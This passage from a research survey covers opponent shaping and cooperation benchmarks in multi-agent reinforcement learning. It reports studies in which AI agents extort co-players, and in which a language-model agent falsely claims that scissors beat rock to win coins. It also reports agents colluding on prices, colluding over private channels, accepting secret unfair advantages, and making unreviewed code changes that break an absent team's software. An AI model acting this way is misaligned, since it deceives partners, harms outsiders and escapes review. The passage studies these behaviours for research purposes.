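Watching a co-player learn over many episodes takes a lot of computation. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this by assuming that a co-player tends to choose actions with high Q-values:

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where the sum runs over all the co-player's actions b′. Those Q-values depend on how the agent will respond, so the agent can change them. Suppose the co-player expects the same return from cooperating and defecting, and therefore cooperates half the time. If the agent starts to retaliate and this lowers the value of defecting by 1 point, the formula predicts cooperation 73% of the time. LOQA adds this effect to the usual actor-critic update:

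A₁ · (∇₁ log π₁ + ∇₁ log π̂₂)

The second term makes the co-player's action more likely if that action turned out well for the agent. In a small version of Coins, LOQA took 2 hours to train and POLA took 8. LOQA agents earned 0.30 per step with each other, close to the 0.35 earned by agents that always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 per step to an agent that always defected. On boards larger than 3 × 3, no POLA or M-FOS run reached the highest performance threshold, while every LOQA run reached it on boards up to 6 × 6. LOQA will not shape a co-player whose actions do not depend on its own Q-values, such as one that follows a fixed rule.

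#### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a change in the advantage. The agent replaces its usual advantage A₁ with

A*ₜ = A₁,ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁,ₖ) · A₂,ₜ

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum records whether things have recently gone better or worse for the agent than its critic expected. A₂ measures whether the current step is good for the co-player. The sign of their product decides how the extra term affects an action:

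| Recent past, for the agent | Action helps the co-player | Action hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose βγ is 0.5, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the co-player. If the past sum is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the agent learns to help. If the past sum is −2, the modified advantage is −4. A benevolent agent with a self-referenced advantage would give the co-player's advantage the same weight in both cases.

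Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update terms, under certain conditions, have a similar form to LOQA's. They also prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method can steer agents away from it during learning but cannot move them out once they have settled there.

For groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds up the extra terms for all co-players. It multiplies each co-player's advantage by the same number, the sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent therefore becomes less friendly to all co-players after one of them robs it, or after its own mistakes lower its reward.

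Advantage Alignment still did well in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five trained agents played with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a long-trained exploiter scores 1, it scored 1.63, while the next best methods scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues tested the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

### Paying others to learn

LOLA agents can shape a co-player only through their moves in the game, which they also need for earning reward. Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), by Yang and colleagues, gives each agent a separate way to shape others. In addition to an ordinary policy, each agent has an incentive function that rewards each of the others based on what they do.

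In the smallest Escape Room, one of two agents must pull the lever so that the other can leave. Pulling loses 1 point and leaving earns 10. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 points for pulling, the puller gains 1 point overall and the giver gains 8. But ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning to give these points. The recipient may need many updates before it changes its behaviour, so within any one episode giving the points seems to bring no benefit.

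LIO therefore traces the effect of a payment through the recipient's learning:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each recipient j updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ, using its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts its incentive parameters ηᵢ to raise Jᵢ, its own return from the game in the new episode, minus a penalty for the payments it made in the first.

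The gradient of Jᵢ in step 4 is

Σⱼ (∇_ηᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ

The first factor measures how the rewards given to j changed what j learned, and the second measures how that change affected the giver. LOLA's extra term has the same structure but relies on a predicted learning step, while LIO measures the effect after the recipient has taken the step, which is less noisy.

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns 1 point more per round than cooperating, so a payment for cooperation works if it exceeds any payment for defection by more than 1 point. LIO agents also consistently reached the optimum in Escape Room and found a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup.

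LASE agents reward a co-player for an action that has already helped, whereas LIO agents offer incentives to influence what the recipient will do next. LIO's incentives therefore need not shrink as the recipient becomes reliable, but the giver has to know or estimate the others' observations, actions and rewards, and must assume that they learn by reinforcement.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool

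The methods so far either build in a learning rule for the co-player or treat one agent as a fast learner and the other as a slow learner that observes it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids both and uses sequence models, which can adapt to a co-player within an episode by reading the history of play, while their parameters stay fixed.

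The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against another learning agent and half the time against a simple player defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, whether they used a standard actor-critic method or a new method that plans using the sequence model's predictions.

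Weis and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Agents that trained only against other learning agents ended in mutual defection, as did agents that trained in the mixed pool but were told at the start of each episode whom they were facing. Neither group needed to work out a co-player's strategy from its behaviour.

Three further experiments show why this need matters:

1. **Adaptation.** An agent trained only against the random players learned to identify each one during an episode and switch to its best response.
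2. **Extortion.** Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its co-player can be led into one-sided cooperation.
3. **Cooperation.** When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in what the networks learned.

The earlier example explains this seemingly paradoxical last step. Against an agent with c = 0.6 and d = 0, a co-player that always cooperates earns 0.2 points per round more than one that never does. Extortion works only because the victim gains slightly by cooperating, so when both agents extort each other, both have a reason to cooperate more.

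Weis and colleagues take this explanation from Meulemans and colleagues, whose learning-aware policy gradients train an agent over a period in which its co-player updates several times. There, cooperation also required a mixed population of naive learners and shaping agents. Agents learned extortion because they faced naive learners, and playing against other shaping agents turned that extortion into cooperation. Weis and colleagues' 2026 study shows that one agent can fill both roles, adapting quickly within an episode and shaping others slowly through training. So far the evidence comes from small networks in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

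### Shaping between language models

Agents built on language models can also shape each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One copy learned after every 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, learned only after five episodes and had a count of all the outcomes so far in its prompt.

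In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 point per round each. A shaper, which is trained across its co-player's learning updates, earned 3.96 while its co-player earned 0.10. In the Stag Hunt, ordinary pairs averaged 1.30 each because most settled on the safe, low-scoring option, but both players earned 3.96 when one was a shaper. Giving an ordinary learner a longer record of the game did not have this effect, so the shaper's advantage came from training across its co-player's updates. However, the models could only choose between two fixed moves and could not talk to each other.

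Talking gives a selfish agent more ways to exploit others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a bargaining game in which each player privately learns whether it holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values coins at 10 points each, and the other values them at 1. The players exchange messages, then make their claims to the coins at the same time. An agent trained for its own reward learned to exploit a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort. It sometimes got the larger model to give up its coins by insisting that scissors beat rock.

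Piche and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three ways. The table gives the average points per round in the bargaining game:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
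| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in exchange for protection against selfish players. A new selfish agent trained against it could not exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. But the method took some advantage of partners that never retaliate (last row). It was also unreliable, as two of eight runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a different model family failed.

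### A search for new update rules

Human researchers designed all the update rules above. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead learned one by training a network. Their method, DUOS, uses a separate network to update the agent's policy. After every match, this network takes the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. It is trained to maximize the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. In the first stage of training, 40% of lifetimes were against a copy of the agent, 40% were against naive learners, and the rest were against players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later stages added opponents trained specifically to exploit the rule.

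DUOS learned to shape other learners even though this objective has no explicit shaping term. By the end of 50 matches in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then repeated the matches with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy had caused its earlier cooperation. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds.

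In Coins, DUOS learned an ordinary update rule and did not shape its co-player. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of the rule was too restrictive for this game, because it could only scale a standard learning step up or down. They also compared DUOS with other methods in a tournament across five games, and it had the best average score. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because neither passed their checks against the published results.

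### Who gains from shaping

A shaping agent models its co-player for its own benefit, so it has no reason to spare a co-player that it can exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners fared as follows. Garcia Segura and colleagues used positive payoffs, so their figures compare only with each other:

| Shaper | Shaper's reward | Naive learner facing it | Naive learner facing another naive learner |
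|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| Language-model shaper | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

LOLA took the larger share but still left the naive learner better off than mutual defection would have. The two methods with longer horizons left the learner worse off, so better prediction of how others learn increased the harm.

The main reply is that shaping agents cooperate when they meet each other. Agents scored −1.04 each in LOLA pairs and −1.01 each in M-FOS pairs, close to the −1 they would get by cooperating fully. Foerster and colleagues also found that agents gain by switching from naive learning to LOLA, and if every agent switched, there would be no naive learners left to exploit.

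But this holds only under certain conditions. Each agent must be able to shape the other and open to being shaped, and neither can be much better at shaping. M-FOS exploited LOLA, even though LOLA is also a shaping method. Training also matters, since M-FOS needed its gradual schedule and Weis and colleagues' agents needed the mixed pool. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when trained against naive learners and to reciprocate when trained against other M-FOS agents. The game also has to reward compromise. In Chicken, two LOLA agents mostly crashed, and in Lee and colleagues' tournament DUOS mostly crashed into M-FOS and SHAPER because none of them swerved.

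People who use or live alongside AI systems may be closer to the naive learner, because they adapt to those systems, usually without planning for how the systems will adapt in turn. If a robot always blocks a corridor, for example, staff can learn to take the long way round, and the robot's return goes up because they stay out of its way.

The shaping term is zero for bystanders who do not learn from the agent's behaviour. The villagers downstream of Cleanup's river have no policy to update, so LOLA has no learning to influence and LIO has no learner to reward. Mutual shaping may even hurt bystanders. For example, two shops whose programs set prices are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping prices high. If the programs shape each other into cooperating, the shops' customers pay more.

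Shaping can serve other ends if the agent has a different objective. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed their shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. Its co-player kept the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1.00. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs would not have been enough, because the stable outcome was then for the shaper to cooperate while its co-player defected. A designer could also add bystanders' returns to V₁ in LOLA's update, and the agent would then try to teach its co-players not to harm them. None of these experiments included a bystander.

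## How cooperation and effects on others are tested

Agents that train together often develop private conventions, so a benchmark for cooperation has to pair them with partners they did not train with. To test whether agents are considerate, it also has to measure how their actions affect those outside the group. Several established benchmarks use unfamiliar partners, but few measure effects on outsiders.

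### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind, tests how well agents get on with strangers. Without such a test, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) argues, researchers could mistake agents that have merely overfitted to one another for progress. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite with about 85 test scenarios, and it now has more than 250. Each test has four parts:

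1. The substrate is the game itself, with its map, objects and rules. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train on it for as long as their designers like.
2. The background population consists of bots that the focal agents do not meet in training.
3. A scenario puts a certain number of focal agents and bots into one substrate.
4. The score is the average return of the focal agents, R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ Rᵢ, where i runs over the m focal agents only.

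Designers make a bot by training a network to pursue simple goals, such as cleaning the river, and then writing a short script that switches between them. One bot in Cleanup cleans only when other players do. In some scenarios the focal agents are visitors among a majority of bots and have to adapt to unfamiliar customs. In others they are the residents, and these scenarios test whether they keep cooperating when, for example, a few free riders arrive.

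### What won the contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the games. These were Cleanup, an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-planting game for 16 players, and Territory, in which nine players claim walls and can permanently eliminate each other. In the final round, agents from 23 teams played 51 scenarios. The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 matched the worst of several earlier baselines and 1 matched the best. Eight teams scored above 1.

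The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game, and used no learning. In Cleanup, its agents first lined up along a wall so that they could recognise each other. The two nearest the water went to clean it, and left for the orchard once they had seen enough other players in the river. In Territory, its agents fired a harmless beam to identify themselves as members of the group and attacked players that did not fire one. One video from the contest shows two focal agents killing the only bot and then sharing the territory.

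The contest score can reward focal agents for harming background players, because it averages only the focal agents' returns. Suppose two focal agents and one background player would each earn 10 points if they left each other alone. If the focal agents eliminate the background player and earn 13 each, the group's total falls from 30 to 26, but the contest score rises from 10 to 13. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules.

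The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, but ranked entries only by how well the focal agents did. They have since recommended scoring the background players' returns too. They also recommended ranking entries game by game, because the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others.

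Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the entries to see which abilities their scores reflected. Each scenario came with labels for what it demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For demand j in test i, the model sets the chance of success at

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if the demand is present and 0 if it is not, θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet it, and ρ is its chance of success when nothing social is required. The expected score is the product of these values over all seven demands in the model. High-scoring entries stood out for a high ρ, while some lower-scoring ones had a higher estimated ability to reciprocate and follow conventions. The labels were sparse, and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly, so the individual ability estimates are rough. But they agree with what the organisers saw in the videos.

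A result reported on Melting Pot may also involve no strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) used four of the games without their test scenarios and gave every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. This tests whether a team can learn to work together, not how agents behave with strangers.

### Overcooked

In Overcooked, the soup-making game from the theory-of-mind experiments, two cooks share every reward. The game became one of the most popular tests of coordination with new partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents mostly failed with a new partner because the partner led them into situations they had never seen in training. The original game therefore mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, which is simpler than coordination. The new version adds chance events and information that only one cook has, and in some of its kitchens the cooks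 have to agree on a signal while they play.

For a long time, learning methods did badly on these kitchens. In a study from November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, took a different approach. They asked language models to write a program that would play well with independently written programs. The model had two hours to test its program with a copy of itself and revise it, and the finished program then played without the model. The table gives average returns in three of the six kitchens. In each pair of numbers, the first is for play with a copy and the second for play with an agent from a separate run of the same method:

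| Method | Wide demonstration kitchen | Simple kitchen with private information | Wide kitchen that needs a new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 195, 40 | 154, −55 | 194, −30 |
| Self-play with more varied situations | 192, 60 | 156, −17 | 137, −12 |
| Training with a varied population | 45, 13 | 64, 46 | 95, 23 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 213, 211 | 138, 137 | 214, 177 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 212, 203 | 134, 134 | 231, 218 |

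Self-play would look as good as the best programs in the middle column if we looked only at the first number. In the second row, more varied training closed little of the gap, which supports Gessler and colleagues' claim that playing well in the new kitchens takes more than wide experience.

The models may have read about the benchmark, but memory of it is unlikely to explain most of the result. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could reconstruct a layout. The programs also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves, and when paired with programs written by other models. Weaker models did worse.

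### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards. They can give only a few hints and have to work out why a partner gave a particular one. Testing agents with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of human games to build bots that imitate human players, as described in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They released only 3,079 games to other researchers, to encourage methods that learn from little data.

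Chirra and colleagues used these bots and another that follows written conventions popular among human players. The highest possible score is 25:

| Agent | With a copy | With another run | With human-like bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Independent PPO with more random play | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
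| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that a common test of coordination with strangers, pairing agents from separate runs of one method, can be misleading. More random play raised the score on this test from 15.6 to 24.4, but the agents did slightly worse with human-like bots. The separate runs had learned to play in the same way, which differed from how people play.

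The agent in the last row learned by self-play, with an extra loss that penalised it for departing from the program's choices. It scored higher with the convention bot than the 21.1 that bot scores with itself. However, the human-like bots in this card game are substitutes for people, and Chirra and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with humans.

Neither game tests what an agent does when its interests conflict with a partner's, because all players receive the same reward and an agent never gains by harming a partner.

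### SocialJax

SocialJax has nine games with individual rewards, most of them derived from Melting Pot. They include Coins, Cleanup and three forms of Harvest. Training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard tools, which can require more than 1,000 processors.

Guo and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to check that the games are dilemmas. These diagrams show how an agent's average reward for cooperating, and for defecting, changes with the number of co-players that cooperate. Agents have an incentive to defect wherever the reward for defecting is higher.

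Each game also has its own measure of behaviour, such as the number of river tiles that agents clean, the apples they leave standing or the mushrooms they eat that reward only others. These measures can reveal cooperation that is not visible in the returns. However, a count of clean tiles does not distinguish seven agents sharing the work from one agent doing it all. SocialJax also lacks Melting Pot's background bots, so its standard results are for agents that trained together.

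### Language models with a shared resource

GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tests whether language-model agents can share a fishery, a pasture or a river without ruining it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the fishery's rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, all agents take their catch at once, and the remaining fish double, up to 100. If fewer than 5 units are left, the lake collapses. If five agents each take 10 units from a full lake, the 50 left grow back to 100, so the agents can take the same amount every round.

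When Piatti and colleagues introduced the test in 2024, only a small fraction of models sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term effects of overfishing. Because these were failures of prediction, they are weak evidence of whether the agents cared about each other.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the benchmark's five measures: survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse. Total gain, like collective return, does not show how evenly the agents share, and it can be higher when they destroy the resource. Five careful agents catch 600 units in 12 rounds. If they emptied the lake in the last round, they would catch 650, and the total would not include the loss to anyone who hoped to fish there afterwards.

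Agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) could also write laws, fine each other and expel members. These powers raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted against those laws. These votes count as failures if the test measures only group survival, although refusing to sacrifice a member could also reflect concern for that member.

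Negotiation tests show effects on others if they record each side's result. In Piche and colleagues' bargaining game, the other player's points revealed when an agent had persuaded its partner to give up coins, which the deal rate alone would not have shown. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the test with strangers to this setting, using a 2024 contest in which language-model agents met varied partners in situations described in words and had to find opportunities for mutual gain.

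### Choices that change the result

The choice of welfare measure matters less in some games than in others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares the sum of two players' payoffs, the lower payoff and a form of Nash welfare. The same outcomes are best under all three measures in 90% of its scenarios, and the exceptions are all games of Chicken. But these games have only two players with two actions each. Mohamed and colleagues' results show that the measures can differ sharply in Cleanup, where agents can divide the work unequally.

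Many test episodes cannot make up for few training runs. The contest organisers played 80 episodes per scenario with most final entries, which gives a precise score for those agents but does not show whether training again with the same method would produce equally good ones. If a method fails in a quarter of runs, as Advantage Alignment did with language models (two of eight), a study with three runs has a 42% chance (0.75³) of including no failures, and one with eight runs has a 10% chance.

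The number of pairs in cross-play can similarly overstate the evidence. Six agents form 30 ordered pairs, but each agent appears in ten of them, so one unusual agent affects a third of the results. Chirra and colleagues' comparisons rest on six runs per model, however many games each pair plays.

Reporting the best of several runs raises a method's score even when the method hasn't improved. If the runs' scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. The Melting Pot contest ranked each team by the best of up to three entries on the final scenarios. Teams had also received scores on 12 of those 51 scenarios during a practice phase and could adjust their agents in response, so nearly a quarter of the final test was not entirely new.

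The same problem arises when researchers choose a method's settings on some random seeds and then report results on those seeds, because the score includes the luck that made those settings look best. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this by testing the chosen settings on new seeds. A fair comparison also gives every method the same amount of tuning, since a well-tuned new method will often beat an old one left at its default settings.

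### When cooperation harms outsiders

The games above count only the players' welfare. The best-studied case of cooperation that harms outsiders is price-setting, where the customers pay.

Q-learning agents can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. Language models have since done the same. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices 36% above the competitive benchmark, while four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. When Q-learning agents competed with language models, coordination broke down.

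Researchers disagree about what a test for collusion should measure. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that high prices harm consumers whatever the agents' reasoning. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) objects that high prices do not prove collusion, since agents may have misread their market. In a cartel, a firm that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate until undercutting is no longer profitable, so a test has to make one agent cut its price and observe how the others respond. Prices are enough to measure harm to consumers, but the remedy depends on why prices are high.

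FavorBench (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026, *The Helpful Agent Problem*) measures harm to outsiders more directly. Two language-model agents work on separate tasks in the same software project, and sometimes one needs a change that only the other can make. A reviewer normally checks such changes but becomes unavailable. A third team relies on some of the same files but is absent and cannot object. In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks that team's software, although a safe alternative always exists.

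Agents got no reward for helping each other, but they did so in 47% of tasks. To test whether a favour had caused harm, Choudhury and colleagues undid only that favour and checked whether the absent team's tests passed again. By this measure, 44% of completed favours in trap tasks were harmful. The rate was 25% to 75% for three of the four models, but at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which often found the safe alternative.

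Choudhury and colleagues tried several remedies on one model:

| Condition | Trap tasks with a favour | Favours that caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Reports of downstream errors | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Reports that identify the change responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% |

With the reports, agents helped each other more and did less damage. This suggests that they had caused much of the harm because they didn't know the consequences of their actions. Some harm remained even when agents knew which earlier changes had broken something.

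Other tests look for coalitions inside a team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how far a coalition's actions reduce the team's joint reward, compared with normal operation. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude when two agents had a private channel. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose harmless actions, so a test based only on messages can overstate the damage. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models accepted secret advantages over other players while acknowledging that these were unfair. In both studies, the agents harmed are players. If a coalition served the whole team at the expense of someone outside it, the joint reward would not fall, so Colosseum's measure would not detect the harm.

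### Tests with a true bystander

Few tests include a bystander who takes no part in the task, and most of those that do are recent and use language models. In *HarvestBench* (2026), crews of agents cooperate on a transport task, and sparing the animals in their way uses extra fuel. The instructions never mention the animals. The benchmark measures what an agent will give up to avoid harm, whereas an older one, SafeLife, records only whether an agent destroys things in its path. *ClashBench* (2026) gives a coding agent a task that competes for resources with a program already running.

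The closest example in reinforcement learning is the grid world in which an assistant helped a user and often reduced a bystander's control. Yang and colleagues compared this assistant with one that acted at random. A different baseline, such as no assistant, could change which cases count as harm. The training objective significantly changed the frequency of harm only when the assistant could move any box. The bystander followed a fixed planning rule and never adapted to the assistant. Only one agent learned, so the test does not cover groups whose cooperation harms a bystander.

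Cleanup with a village downstream could become such a test if agents could either push waste down the river or use a slower method that removed it altogether. They would also have to be able to see the village, since otherwise the test would measure whether they knew about it rather than whether they were indifferent to it.

The researchers would then run the same agents with the village removed. If the agents still chose the slow method, their earlier choice of it would not be evidence of consideration for the village. By making the slow method slower, the researchers could find out how many apples the group would give up to spare the village. They could also pair an agent with unfamiliar bots that push waste downstream, to see whether it joins in. Testing the agent with villages whose needs differ from those in training would show whether it had learned more than one fixed habit.

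The village's losses would also need a separate score. If the quick method brought the group 300 more apples but left the village 200 points worse off, a combined score would rise by 100.

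## Engineering difficulties

*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) surveys what makes several learning agents harder to train than one. In every type of problem it covers, each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and each added agent increases the computation required. In some problems it is also hard to tell which agent caused a result. An agent that is supposed to consider third parties must also find out who is there, and if its reward depends on an estimate of their welfare, it may learn to raise the estimate without helping anyone.

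### Co-players that keep changing

When other agents update their policies, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the environment's rules stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods. These updates also make an agent's knowledge of others outdated. For example, a critic's estimate for a crossing goes out of date when a co-player no longer stops there.

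Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample again and again. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two remedies on Q-learners in small StarCraft battles. One multiplies the loss on each stored step by a weight:

π_now(a₋ᵢ | s) / π_then(a₋ᵢ | s)

The importance weight is the probability that the other agents would repeat their recorded actions today, divided by the probability of those actions when they were recorded. If each of four other agents has become ten times less likely to repeat its action, the weight is 0.0001. Such extreme values make learning erratic, so the researchers kept the weights between 0.01 and 2. The other remedy, a fingerprint, gives the Q-function two more inputs, the training iteration and the rate of random exploration when the experience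 was recorded. The Q-function can then assign different values to the same situation early and late in training.

Fingerprints helped much more than importance weights in networks without memory. Networks with memory gained less from either, because they could already identify episodes from early in training by how randomly the agents moved.

Walden and colleagues sampled recent steps more often. With their settings, the average sampled step was about 100,000 steps old, compared with 375,000 for uniform sampling from a full buffer. Their predators learned faster than standard MADDPG predators, again in a single run. The drawback for a considerate agent is that accidents involving bystanders may be rare, and an agent that favours recent experience will seldom revisit them.

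Stored rewards also become outdated if the reward function changes during training, as it does when an agent keeps revising its estimate of how others fare. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou et al., 2026), a language model set the weights of five extra reward terms, such as one for avoiding collisions. Without these terms, teams succeeded at a navigation task 74.4% of the time. When the language model revised the weights during training, success fell to 15.2%, because the buffer mixed rewards computed with different weights across up to 5,000 episodes and the learning target kept changing. When the weights changed gradually, success rose to 86.7%.

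The extra terms were only about 5% as large as the ordinary reward, so keeping a social term small does not make it safe to change. They had the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential like the one that makes inferred rewards ambiguous. Such terms leave the best policy unchanged only while Φ stays fixed. If it changes from Φₜ to Φₜ₊₁ between entering a state and leaving it, the gain and the loss no longer cancel, and the agent's return contains a leftover

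γᵗ⁺¹[Φₜ(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁)]

#### Noticing a change

An agent could also try to detect when its experience has become unreliable. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained MADDPG pairs on a speaker-and-listener task and changed the goal after 20,000 episodes. Their detector smooths the pair's returns, measures how abruptly the smoothed value moves, and raises an alarm when recent movements differ from earlier ones. They compared it with two simpler versions:

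| Signal tested | Episodes from the change to the first alarm | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of smoothed returns | 251 | 11 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 |
| Raw returns | 18,424, in one run of three | 0 |

The second version raised a false alarm about every 67 episodes, so an alarm within 104 episodes of the change is no better than chance, even though that was the shortest delay of the three. The full method raised a false alarm about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes suggests that it did respond to the change, though there were only three runs. All three versions monitor the team's return, so none would detect a change in a co-player's behaviour that affected only a bystander.

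Learning can also make agents appear to influence each other when they do not. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's past actions help to predict another's next action. The usual test compares the measured value with values computed after shuffling one agent's actions. They applied this test to pairs of learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. It reported influence in 100% of pairs in a social dilemma and 99.95% in a coordination game. All the learners explored less as training went on, so their actions shared a trend, which shuffling destroyed. Shuffling only within blocks of training time preserved the trend and reduced the rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% expected by chance. With four learners in the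 dilemma, the rate was still 9.8% after shuffling within blocks.

### The cost of more agents

If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 5² = 25 joint actions and ten agents have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. A table with one value for each joint action soon becomes impossible to fill. MADDPG's critics avoid the table, but there is one critic per agent and each critic's input grows with the number of agents, so the total input size grows with the square of that number. The review *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the critics' errors also increase with the number of agents.

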